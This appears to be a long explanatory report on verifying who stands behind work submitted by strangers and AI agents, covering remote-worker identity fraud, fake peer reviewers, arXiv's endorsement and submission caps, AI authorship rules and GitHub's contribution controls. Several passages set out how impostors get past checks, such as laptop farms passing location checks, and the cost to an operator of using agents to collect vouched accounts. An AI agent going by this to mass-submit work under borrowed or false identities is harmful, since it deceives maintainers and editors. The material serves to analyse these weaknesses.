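Adding more checks helps less than one might expect, because their failures are not independent. A man who has rented out his identity really does own the passport, the face, the house and the bank account, so he passes a check on each of them. If four checks each caught 80% of false identities and their failures were independent, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would get past all four. But if a tenth of false identities are rented, about a tenth will get through however many checks of this sort a company adds.

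### The North Korean remote workers

North Korea's government, which is under heavy international sanctions, has used these weaknesses for years to earn money by having skilled technology workers take remote jobs abroad under false identities. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged 14 people in a case involving about 70 employers and about $3 million, an average of roughly $43,000 per employer. US residents ran "laptop farms" for the scheme, keeping company computers in American homes while the workers controlled them from abroad.

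A laptop farm passes the location check because the computer is in the United States. The employer mails it to an American address, and it connects to the internet from there every working day.

Stolen identities can also get a worker through the hiring process. In July 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean as a software engineer under a stolen American identity. In each of four video interviews, the company confirmed that the person matched the photograph on the application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found no problems because it covered the real American's history. KnowBe4 found out only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

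That check failed because the interviewers compared the face on the screen with a photograph the applicant had supplied. It would have been much harder to pass if they had independently obtained the photograph on the victim's own passport or driving licence and used that instead.

An identity check can miss a rented identity, where a real person gets the job under their own name and someone else does the work. The Justice Department described a Maryland man who got jobs with at least 13 US companies between 2021 and 2024 and let people overseas do the work. The companies paid him more than $970,000. At one of them, the chief executive interviewed him by video, inspected his passport and driving licence, and took a screenshot of him holding them up. This did not expose him because the documents and the face were genuine. A demanding technical interview might have, since prosecutors said he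 had none of the software experience on his résumé.

An employer also has the advantage of seeing the person again. It can ask an employee to join a video call without warning, or put questions about yesterday's code to the same person it interviewed. These checks test whether the verified person is doing the work, which is where a rented identity is weakest. But they are intrusive and take up the time of someone who understands the work. A lender who lives at the address and keeps a phone nearby can easily pass repeated selfie checks.

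The workers in these cases were people who used AI, not autonomous agents, but the cases still apply to agents because the checks never examined who did the work. To get through them, an overseas programmer and an agent both need someone to cooperate for about an hour at the start and an account to work through afterwards. Once that person has passed the selfie check and handed over the account, neither the marketplace nor the client can easily tell whether the work is being done by a programmer in another country or by a program.

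Agents do change the economics of renting identities. A programmer has only so many working hours, so a scheme built on human labour needs more workers as it takes on more jobs. Suppose someone lends their identity for $500 a month. If a human worker uses it for one full-time job, the rent is $500 per job per month. If an agent uses it to send 500 pitches or proposals in that month, the rent is $1 for each. People willing to lend their names would then be the scarce resource, and the deceiver would try to use each name as much as possible. But heavy use is risky, because it can look as improbable as Kai Gritun's did.

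Newsrooms and open-source projects are more exposed than these employers were. They seldom see a passport, and many of their contributors finish one piece of work and never return, so there is no second meeting where someone might notice that a different person has appeared. But a magazine that publishes a bad article usually loses a fee and some credibility, while an employer has given a stranger access to its internal systems.

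### The cost to writers nobody knows

The false Caroline Williams clearly harmed the real one, who told Columbia Journalism Review that she had no idea how many editors now had her on a mental list of people to avoid. Bad pitches in a freelancer's name could damage a reputation that took years to build, even with editors she has never met. But Williams had contacts who knew her and a public profile she could use to deny involvement, and both helped clear her name.

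Early-career writers have neither. "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me," said Maher, who dislikes the effect on junior people. Looi, who teaches journalism, also expects editors to take fewer chances on new writers. Cutts argues that the loss of trust threatens the field's diversity and openness. If an editor used to accept one in fifty pitches from unknown writers and now accepts one in a hundred, an honest beginner has to send twice as many pitches for each commission, which adds to the editor's inbox.

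Many of the new checks favour people who are already visible. A LinkedIn check works well for a writer with ten years of posts and a few hundred colleagues, but it shows almost nothing about a new graduate with a month-old account, which an impostor could also have made. Looi gives this as another reason for journalists to have some public profile, while acknowledging that keeping one takes work and that not everyone wants one. A writer hiding from a violent former partner or reporting on a dangerous government may have very good reasons to avoid having one.

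Location is a particularly poor substitute for checking the work. The man behind Joseph Wales lived in Nairobi and Undark's caller said she was in Pakistan, so an overworked editor might start ignoring pitches from both countries. That would turn away honest Kenyan and Pakistani journalists without stopping impostors, who could lie about where they live.

A short call about the work is fairer than any of these, because a beginner who has done the reading can pass it without clips, contacts or a famous name. It still excludes some people, including those who have poor phone or internet connections, cannot easily speak on the phone, or write English much better than they speak it. Looi says the journalists he deals with have been understanding about the extra checks and more than willing to do them. But they are mostly people an editor has already decided to answer, and a new writer whose pitch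 gets no reply never gets a call.

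## How do journals, preprint servers and conferences check who is submitting?

Journals and conferences deal with many strangers, and have traditionally asked for only an email address from anyone who wanted to submit a paper, review one or join an editorial board. According to *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*, an announcement from STM, the main association of scientific publishers, fraudsters have exploited this, contributing to a steep increase in retractions, where journals withdraw published papers.

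### What the usual signals prove

A university email address is better evidence of identity than a free one because the university decides who gets it. The journal normally emails a link to the address for the submitter to click. A click shows that the submitter can read mail sent there, but not that the university gave the address to the person named on the paper or that this person still works there.

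An ORCID identifier is a free 16-digit number that distinguishes researchers who share a name. Anyone with an email address can register one in any name. Because the numbers are public, typing one into a form doesn't show that it belongs to the person submitting. If a journal makes authors sign in to ORCID, it can confirm that they control the account. *Trust markers* are stronger evidence. These are entries that another organisation has added to the record, such as a university confirming that the holder works there, and ten years of them would be hard to fabricate quickly. But someone who bought a place on a published paper can get the same entry from the publisher as someone who wrote it.

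Many journals also email every listed co-author to ask whether they agreed to the submission. This would expose a paper that uses a famous professor's name without permission, if the email reaches the professor. The submitter often supplies the addresses, and can enter a free account opened in the professor's name. An editor can avoid this by taking the address from the professor's department or an earlier paper. The check also achieves little if the journal treats a lack of reply as consent.

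The best-known endorsement system belongs to arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. An established arXiv author can confirm that a newcomer's work belongs in the field. How much an endorsement proves depends on what the endorser looked at.

### False reviewers with real university addresses

Reviewers submit work too, and a fake reviewer can get a bad paper accepted. Suppose a conference accepts papers that average at least 6 out of 10 from three reviewers. A paper that two honest reviewers rate 5 will normally be rejected. But if its author secretly controls the third reviewer, that reviewer can give it a 9 and raise the average to 6.3.

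Staff at OpenReview, a non-profit platform that connects authors with reviewers, found 94 profiles with false identities among thousands of reviewer profiles set up for AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. The impostors had confirmed email addresses at reputable universities in 92 of these cases, according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). The other two profiles used addresses at institutions that no longer exist. Whoever controls such an institution's domain can create any address there.

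This kind of impersonation requires help from inside a university. Someone there creates an email address in a researcher's name and forwards its mail to an outside account, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine. Whoever controls that account can then register as the researcher and review their own papers or those of accomplices. In *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) blame weaknesses in how conferences both recruit and verify reviewers.

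These figures show that a confirmed university address is weak evidence of identity when an impostor has an accomplice in the right office. They don't measure how well the email check works. Nearly all of the 94 had passed it, so the figures don't show how many impostors it stopped, and nobody can count the false profiles that OpenReview's staff missed.

### Paper mills and borrowed names

Paper mills are businesses that produce manuscripts, often with made-up data, and sell places in the list of authors. They may also supply the reviewers. The Society for Scholarly Publishing has described researchers using false identities to become guest editors, who can decide what a special issue accepts. By far the largest clean-up was at Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, which retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, most of them from special issues.

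Paper mills supply conferences as well as journals. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, points to evidence that the mills had offered many conference papers for sale before anyone submitted them. She has also found more preprints meant to increase citations, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*.

A paper mill's customer may well be a real researcher with a genuine university address and ORCID account. Such a customer passes every identity check but cannot answer for work they had no part in. This is similar to renting out an identity, except that the person whose name is used is the one who pays.

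Researchers listed without their knowledge, like Caroline Williams, have every reason to object once they find out. A confirmation email sent to the right address will therefore catch this kind of misuse, but it won't catch a submission under the name of someone who was paid for its use.

In 2020, French researchers protesting against their government's science policy invented a co-author called Camille Noûs. A year later the name was on about 180 journal papers, according to a news report in Science. The protesters were open about this, but a paper mill could have secretly exploited the same gap in journals' checks.

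### The publishers' framework

STM set up a group to work on identity in late 2023. The group published its first report in October 2024 and proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025, as one of its members recounts in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026). STM wants each journal to judge its own risk and ask for evidence in proportion, rather than follow a single standard. For example, a journal might accept a confirmed email address from an author but want much stronger evidence from a guest editor who could let through fifty papers.

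UKSG's *STM Association introduces a digital identity framework to enhance research integrity* (2025) describes the main routes as institutional login, trust markers on an ORCID record, and alternatives for people who have neither. With institutional login, the journal sends the researcher to their university's sign-in page, and the university sends back a signed statement that the person has an account. Someone using a forwarded address, as false reviewers have done, would fail this check because the address does not come with a password. An insider who can create a complete staff account could still pass.

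Many honest researchers cannot log in this way. Some are retired or independent, and others work at institutions where everybody uses free email. A journal could check their identity documents, telephone their department or ask a colleague it already knows. A passport shows who someone is but not that they do research, and the other two take up an editor's time.

STM cannot make anyone adopt the framework. In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover presents the recommendations as ideas for discussion, leaves publishers and editorial systems to decide whether to use them, and warns that checks may exclude legitimate users. IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher, took the framework seriously enough to send a speaker to ChronosHub's *Trust Through Verification* (2025), a webinar on putting it into practice. But if only some publishers adopt the framework, a paper mill whose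 reviewers fail the checks at one publisher can take the same manuscript to another.

Even if every journal adopted these checks, they would work better against invented reviewers than against bought authorship. A paper mill needs fake reviewers repeatedly, so it is set back each time a journal blocks a profile. Customers who buy authorship can pass the checks because they use their real identities.

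### arXiv's new rules for newcomers

arXiv checks much less than a journal does. Volunteer moderators look at whether a paper is appropriate and of interest to the field, and they do not review it in depth. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address at a reputable institution. Since 21 January, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, as the science reporter Jones (2026) explains. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, describes the rule as a response to a rising tide of fraudulent submissions.

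In mathematics, arXiv may automatically endorse an author who has an institutional email address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted earlier, according to its *Math Endorsement* page.

arXiv endorsers must have written a minimum number of papers in the field, counting only those between three months and five years old. arXiv tells them to know the newcomer or see the paper, but doesn't expect them to read it in detail or check that it is correct. A supervisor who endorses her own student confirms that the student exists and works in the field, but someone who has only skimmed a stranger's draft has judged a text that an AI model could have written convincingly.

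The rule also moves work from arXiv's moderators to its authors. Monperrus, a computer scientist who endorses newcomers, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review because reading every paper in depth takes too long. He also skims the paper himself, but a manuscript written by an agent could now reach arXiv largely based on another model's review.

These checks mostly burden people outside universities, who often have no supervisor to vouch for them, as a doctoral student would, and have to write to strangers instead. *Open Letter* (2026) describes how one independent researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only the researcher's side of the exchange.

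arXiv has also narrowed what it accepts. Its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. Moderators used to let them in at their own discretion, when such papers were rare and usually good. They have since become one of the easiest things for AI "paper factories" to produce, as The Decoder reports. The change saves the moderators time by relying on journals and conferences, which have false reviewers of their own.

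### Two papers a month

Submissions to arXiv kept rising, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Boboris reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. If each ticket took ten minutes, they would take 1,500 hours, or about nine people working full time for the month. Boboris also says that submissions per author are rising sharply at repositories in general. Endorsement doesn't limit how much an author submits, because each author has to pass it only once in each field.

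From 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out good practice for authors who use AI heavily.

The cap had no visible effect on total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions in October, another record. That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly rise of just under 3% over the previous two years. One month is little evidence, and the total might have been higher without the cap.

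The cap is also easy to avoid without deceiving anybody. It applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Ten colleagues who take turns can post 20 papers a month.

A lone operator using false names would have a harder time. Under the cap, they would need 50 accounts to post 100 papers a month, and since January a new account has generally needed an endorsement as well. The two rules reinforce each other, because the operator would need only 50 suitable email addresses if there were no endorsement rule, and only one endorsed account if there were no cap.

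Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is letting its number of volunteers set the speed of science. She argues that researchers whose agents run analyses overnight are still doing human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a productive author loses a submission whenever a moderator rejects a paper by mistake. This is a strong argument for researchers who read what they post, but arXiv cannot reliably tell them apart from those who don't. The exception is when an author leaves obvious traces, such as references to papers that do not exist, for which arXiv now suspends people for a year. The cap applies equally to careful authors with unusually good tools and to people who had read almost nothing, and both groups contributed to the 40,363 submissions in September.

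### Why AI systems cannot be authors

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub and credited the results to one of its own models. A single submitter posting two papers a month would need 30 years to post them all. Nobody used a false name, but readers still needed to know who would answer for the work.

Most journals already have a rule on AI authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A model can plausibly do the first two, but ICMJE bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in every field,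 gives the same reason and adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. arXiv also bars AI tools from being listed as authors and holds each human author responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it.

An editor who suspects that an author made up data will want the raw files, an explanation from whoever collected the data, and an employer who can investigate. If the editor asks a model for an explanation, it will generate a new one, which may be unrelated to what happened unless somebody kept the logs.

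Under these rules, a person signs the paper and discloses what the AI did. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami) found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Authors report this themselves, so part of the increase may come from a greater willingness to disclose AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) proposes that journals and conferences make detailed disclosure compulsory. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving people credit only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, including taking responsibility for the mathematics.

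Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. By contrast, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. According to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, a February 2026 physics paper had four human authors, who added a fifth, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, "on behalf of" ChatGPT. This gave readers a person to contact.

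A model's name on a paper is very weak evidence of who stands behind it, because anyone who uses Claude could put its name on a manuscript. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof in November 2026 that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979. Anthropic's paper is in the company's own GitHub repository, which is much better evidence than any byline that Anthropic stands behind it.

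### Can a company answer for a paper?

Several of the objections to an AI author don't apply to a company. A company is a legal entity, so it can sign a licence, declare a conflict of interest and be taken to court. It will probably also be easier to find in five years than a student whose university email address has expired.

OpenAI's manuscripts provide some evidence that this can work. On 7 October, the day after publishing them, the company publicly withdrew three and explained that they were affected by a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Journals often take months or years to retract a paper. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026)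 that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. Anyone who agrees might reasonably value fast correction more than a human signature.

But a quick withdrawal does not show that anyone had read the paper first. A mathematician who spent one working day on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost three years. OpenAI could have divided the reading among many people, but readers cannot tell from its name on a manuscript whether anyone read it. The three withdrawals also do not show how many errors remain, since somebody has to read the other manuscripts to find them.

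OpenAI also has less at stake in each paper than an individual researcher does. A young researcher who has to withdraw three of their ten published papers may never get a permanent job. For OpenAI, three papers were 0.4% of one release, and that release also advertised what its models can do.

How much this matters depends on the field. Both proofs about VP and VNP passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust either company about the logic. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and that the paper credits earlier work properly. Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. If a company reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice, readers need someone who observed the mice or can at least produce the records.

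A corporate signature also gives much less assurance when nobody has heard of the company. Paper mills are companies too, so if journals accepted any corporate author, a mill could register a new firm, sign a hundred papers in its name and close it when the retractions began. Accepting only famous firms would stop that, but it would shut out honest small ones. It might be better to require every company to name, for each paper, one employee who has read it and will answer questions about it, which would limit the company to as many papers as its staff had time to read.

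## Can open-source projects rely on people vouching for one another?

On arXiv, a newcomer needs an established author's endorsement. Some open-source projects now have a similar rule, called *vouching*, in which they admit a newcomer because someone they already trust answers for them. Vouching takes up trusted people's time, though. During 2026, GitHub added several restrictions on newcomers that take less of that time, and a maintainer can turn them on from a settings page.

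### GitHub's gates

Since February 2026, projects on GitHub have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who can change the project's code directly. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) suggests turning them off for projects that publish code without wanting contributions, and restricting them to collaborators when a team needs tighter control. Under that restriction, strangers can still read and comment.

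In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a gentler control, a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to wait until one of their pull requests is closed or merged before opening another. Pull requests opened by a person's AI agent count toward the cap, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted people by name, according to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the automatic exemptions GitHub added on 28 October. A maintainer can now let people exceed the cap if their account is at least a certain number of days old, or if the project has already merged at least a certain number of their changes.

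The cap limits how many pull requests a person can have open at once, but not how many they can send over time. Closing a pull request frees its slot, so if a maintainer closes each bad one after six hours, someone with two slots could still send eight in a day. The cap therefore gives more protection to maintainers who respond slowly.

The exemptions rest on weak evidence. An operator can register fifty accounts today and wait a year at almost no cost. Merged work is harder to get, though Kai Gritun had some within two weeks. An agent that sends each project a single pull request, as Kai Gritun mostly did, never needs an exemption. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges this gap and says the company is exploring controls that work across projects.

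Exempting trusted people also carries a risk. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explains that he capped each user's open pull requests for GRASS, a free mapping program, but left the list of exempt people empty, so the cap will still apply if somebody hijacks a regular contributor's account.

### Projects that refuse outside code

A few projects have stopped taking code from outsiders. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, gives the examples of tldraw, which makes drawing software for the web, and Flue, a framework for building agents. Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. Maintainers of such projects prefer to have their own agents write the code.

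This removes much of the verification problem, because the agent now acts for the project. The project chose the model and wrote the instructions, and it can show who approved the result if it keeps better records than Bashi AI did. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has moved in this direction with its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications that had almost 800 pull requests waiting in late June. Four weeks after Vercel introduced a team of specialised agents, they were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged, by the company's own count. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer whom MacManus quotes, says the team comes to trust a particular agent setup after seeing it fix the same kind of bug many times. An outsider's agent has no such record with the project, even if it runs on the same model.

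The drawback is that outsiders can report a fault but cannot learn the project by fixing it. They may not even be able to report it, because since 29 June GitHub has also let projects restrict *issues*, the public threads for reporting problems, to collaborators. Chiang finds this more troubling than limits on pull requests, since people who don't write code depend on issues to report problems.

Most prominent projects with a policy on AI still accept AI-assisted work. Chiang cites Open Source Says No, a site that listed the policies of 221 well-known projects as of 20 November. Twenty-four banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI assistance on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

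### How a newcomer gets through Vouch

Vouch lets strangers contribute to a project but requires them to introduce themselves first. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released it in February 2026 and uses it for Ghostty, his terminal program. He still calls the system experimental in its documentation.

Suppose Amina, a student who has never contributed to Ghostty, notices that it displays some Arabic text wrongly. She opens an issue describing the fault and how she would fix it. A collaborator reads it, thinks she makes sense and replies with the word "vouch". The reply triggers a script that adds her username to VOUCHED.td, a plain text file stored with the project's code, with one name per line. When Amina sends her pull request, a second script checks the file for her name and lets the request through. If she had sent it without opening the issue first, the script could have closed it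 before any maintainer looked at it.

A collaborator can also reply "denounce", with or without a reason. The script then adds the person's username to the same file with a minus sign in front. So everyone is vouched for, denounced or unknown, and each project decides whether to let unknown people in. If it does, a denounced operator can come back with a new account.

The vouch establishes very little about Amina. The collaborator has read a few paragraphs from her account and may not know her real name, or even whether she exists. They have only judged that her next pull request is probably worth reading. The collaborator also risks nothing by being wrong, unless the project has its own rule against careless vouching.

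Projects can read one another's lists, so once Ghostty has admitted Amina, she could also send code to a second project without a new introduction. This saves honest newcomers a lot of repetition, but it also means that anyone admitted by the least careful project in the group can send code to all the others.

Vouch also depends on GitHub continuing to run its scripts. The script that checks pull requests is started by a trigger called pull_request_target, which gives it access to a project's secret keys. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), an attacker could steal those keys if a script started this way ran a stranger's code. GitHub therefore planned to block the trigger in all public projects from December 2 unless a project explicitly allows it. If a project using Vouch overlooked the change, unvouched pull requests would presumably stay open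 again.

### The Linux kernel's web of trust

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, use a much older and stricter form of vouching. They sign one another's public keys, creating a *web of trust*. Two developers usually meet in person, often at a conference, and show each other identification. Each reads out their key's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the key, so the other can check that they have the right key. Each then signs the other's key to state publicly that it belongs to that person.

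These signatures form chains that other people can follow. If Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has signed Anna's key and Anna has signed Ben's, then someone who trusts Torvalds's key has some reason to think Ben's key really belongs to Ben. The evidence gets weaker as the chain gets longer. If each signer checks properly 95% of the time, a chain of four signatures is sound about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so people who rely on such chains usually limit their length. The kernel also requires signatures from two existing developers, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, a group within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the kernel.

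A signed key is much better evidence than a VOUCHED.td entry that a named human exists and controls the key. It doesn't show whether that person means well. A stranger can still email a patch to the kernel's developers, because the keys matter mainly for people who collect others' changes and pass them on to Torvalds.

LF Decentralized Trust identifies two weaknesses in the web of trust. It only works if anyone can see who signed whose key, and some developers have good reasons to keep their relationships private. It also takes a lot of manual work. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who directs IT for the foundation's projects, maintains the collection of kernel developers' keys himself, and the foundation could hardly justify that effort for hundreds of other projects. Meeting in person is also much harder for developers who can't afford to travel or can't get a visa.

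### A web of trust with the relationships hidden

After the XZ attack, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central database of identities. The proposed solution uses two kinds of credential. When two developers, Anna and Ben, meet, their software exchanges signed *relationship credentials*, using identifiers that each created only for this relationship. The kernel project can issue Ben a *membership credential* once he meets its requirements, which might include relationships with two existing members.

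When Ben sends code to another project, he shows it his membership credential. That project checks the kernel's signature and learns that Ben is a member, but not that Anna vouched for him. If a community gives each person only one membership credential, that credential can also serve as a personhood credential. Because Ben's identifier is separate from his key, he can replace a lost key without collecting his signatures again.

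Hiding the relationships would make it harder for outsiders to investigate a false identity. Today, if somebody discovers that Ben's identity is false, anyone can use the public web of signatures to find the two people who signed his key and recheck the other keys they signed. Under the new design, outsiders would have to rely on the kernel project to keep a record of who had vouched for Ben, and to investigate.

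The design should be far quicker to use than signing keys by hand, but a quick exchange may be weaker evidence of identity. At an event for 200 people before the Linux Foundation's 2026 member summit, attendees used an app to form more than 650 connections in a day and exchange relationship credentials, according to LF Decentralized Trust. That is an average of six or seven each. Someone who makes that many connections between talks can confirm that they met those people, but they probably haven't checked anyone's passport. The kernel project would therefore still have to decide what its members must do before vouching for somebody.

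Reed, Gore and Montgomery offered the system to kernel developers in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (2026), at a conference in Prague on 7 October 2026. In their abstract, they promise to demonstrate that kernel.org could adopt it, and LF Decentralized Trust hoped to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review at their summit the next day. The system's developers made both statements before the event. There seems to be no public account of how the maintainers responded, so it is too early to say whether they want the system.

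### Trust that somebody earns and then abuses

None of these systems is a good defence against a contributor who behaves well for two years and then attacks. If XZ Utils had used Vouch, Lasse Collin would have been right to vouch for Jia Tan after the first patch, given the evidence he had.

Signing keys in person would have been a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Somebody would have had to travel, show a document and risk being remembered. A government could arrange that, and LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was the most likely attacker. A rule requiring two signatures would also have needed at least one trusted developer besides Collin, who was working almost alone.

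Membership credentials might have helped more against Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, the probably invented people who pressed Collin to hand over control. If he could have asked each of them for a credential that a community issues only once per person, the attacker would have had to involve two more real people or borrow their credentials. This defense still depends on an overworked maintainer thinking to ask.

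Chiang argues that tighter limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In both the XZ attack and Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread itself through software packages, the harmful releases came from accounts that other people already trusted. He thinks projects need more reviewers and more careful control over permissions. This seems right, and it suggests treating permission to submit code and permission to merge it as separate decisions. Vouching for a contributor lets them submit code that somebody will read, so vouching for the wrong person wastes an hour of a reviewer's time. Letting someone merge code that nobody else has read is far more serious, and a long record of good work is a poor reason to allow it, since a patient attacker will have one too. A project with several maintainers can require a second person to approve every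 change, however senior the sender, but XZ had too few people to do this.

### Reputations gathered by agents

Agents threaten vouching in a different way, by making a good reputation cheap. The collaborator in Amina's example had only her description of a bug to judge by, and a current model can find a real bug and describe it well. Suppose an operator's agent spends 10 cents on each introduction, and one project in twenty vouches for the account. A vouched account then costs the operator $2. If ten projects accept one another's lists, that $2 gets the account into all ten, at 20 cents per project. An operator who needs fifty accounts to stay under various caps would pay $100.

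In-person signatures are much harder to collect this way because an agent cannot attend a conference. But its principal can get a key signed there and may then let the agent use it for everything. The project would know which person to hold responsible, which is an improvement on Kai Gritun's profile, but not whether that person had read the code.

Shared lists can also protect projects. If the 95 projects that received Kai Gritun's work had shared one, a single denouncement could have blocked the account from all of them. But sharing also makes a mistaken denouncement more harmful. The file is normally as public as the rest of the project, and Vouch's documentation gives "Submitted AI slop" as an example of a reason for denouncing someone. An agent's operator can open a new account that afternoon, but Amina, who contributes under her own name and might want a prospective employer to see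 her work, would have a public mark against that name.

A project might improve vouching by limiting each member to, say, five vouches a year, or by suspending a member's right to vouch if two newcomers they vouched for turn out to be fake. Members would then probably check newcomers more carefully. But they would also vouch mainly for people they already know, which favors friends and colleagues of existing contributors and puts everyone else at a disadvantage.

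### What rejection looks like for newcomers

The study of AI slop by Raskin and colleagues gives the clearest picture so far of how projects treat suspect submissions. The team searched pull request titles and labels and found 1,959 matches. One researcher read every match and removed 173 false ones, leaving 1,786 pull requests sent between July 2024 and July 2026. Seven of these had disappeared from GitHub by the time the team manually reviewed the discussions. For the other 1,779, they recorded why maintainers or bots had flagged or closed each one.

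Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786, and 27 were still open when the researchers collected the data. The rest were rejected or withdrawn, half of them within about six hours.

Raskin and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the senders received no reason, but by their own count maintainers gave none for 439 of the 1,779, or about a quarter. That was still the largest single group. Of the 439, 339 came from the two projects that supplied much of the sample: Transformers, a library for running AI models, and Click, a toolkit for command-line programs. In the other 74 projects, about one in ten went unexplained. Some of those senders may have heard the reason elsewhere, since the researchers looked only at comments on the pull requests.

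Other senders received reasons they could do little about. For 117 pull requests, a maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same reason for another 54. Maintainers cited the sender's profile in 82 cases and bots in 12. One bot at Transformers flags new accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many projects within 24 hours. Kai Gritun might well have been flagged on both grounds, but an honest beginner who joined GitHub last week to fix one bug would also be flagged for having a new account, however good the fix.

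The study can't show how many of the senders were honest beginners, and its authors acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's work for AI output. Only 4.1% of senders protested, which could mean that the flags were mostly right. It could also mean that beginners saw no point in arguing with the maintainers after their first contribution was labelled "slop" and removed within hours.

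Newcomers may be finding it harder to get their work accepted, though the evidence is indirect. Raskin and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that merge rates fell in 2025 as the volume of pull requests rose, and that the rate for one-time contributors fell relative to others. But one-time contributors include many careless senders and exclude newcomers who go on to contribute for years. Their merge rate might have fallen because projects became less welcoming, because the submissions got worse, or both.

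### Why maintainers say they have no choice

Maintainers reply that somebody has to read all these submissions, and too few people are available to do it. GitHub says developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across the site in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by 2026. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The number of volunteers who can review them has not grown comparably. Nicholas Tindle, who works on the agent project AutoGPT, told GitHub that the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again.

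The maintainers of Godot, a free program for making video games, write in the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that they put up with the tedium of reviewing because their comments teach newcomers who may one day become maintainers. A newcomer who pastes those comments into a model doesn't learn from them. A project that turns away real beginners to save reviewers' time today will therefore have fewer reviewers in a few years.

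At a minute each, the maintainers of Transformers and Click could have explained all 339 of their silent rejections in under six hours. But someone has to read a change before giving an honest, specific reason for rejecting it, and the silence may well mean that nobody wanted to. A reply can also start an argument, and after the MJ Rathbun affair, maintainers might reasonably worry about who or what they would be arguing with.

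Automated tests can give a sender some reasons for a rejection without using anyone's time, such as that the code does not build or that required tests are missing. They also treat a stranger the same as a friend of the project. Chiang recounts that in January, Stenberg wrote that pull requests were not a problem for curl because nobody had to review one until it had passed all 200 of the project's automated checks. By late October he had introduced the cap of two. Agents are good at passing tests, so these checks are better at removing broken code than at reducing the amount of plausible code that people have to read.

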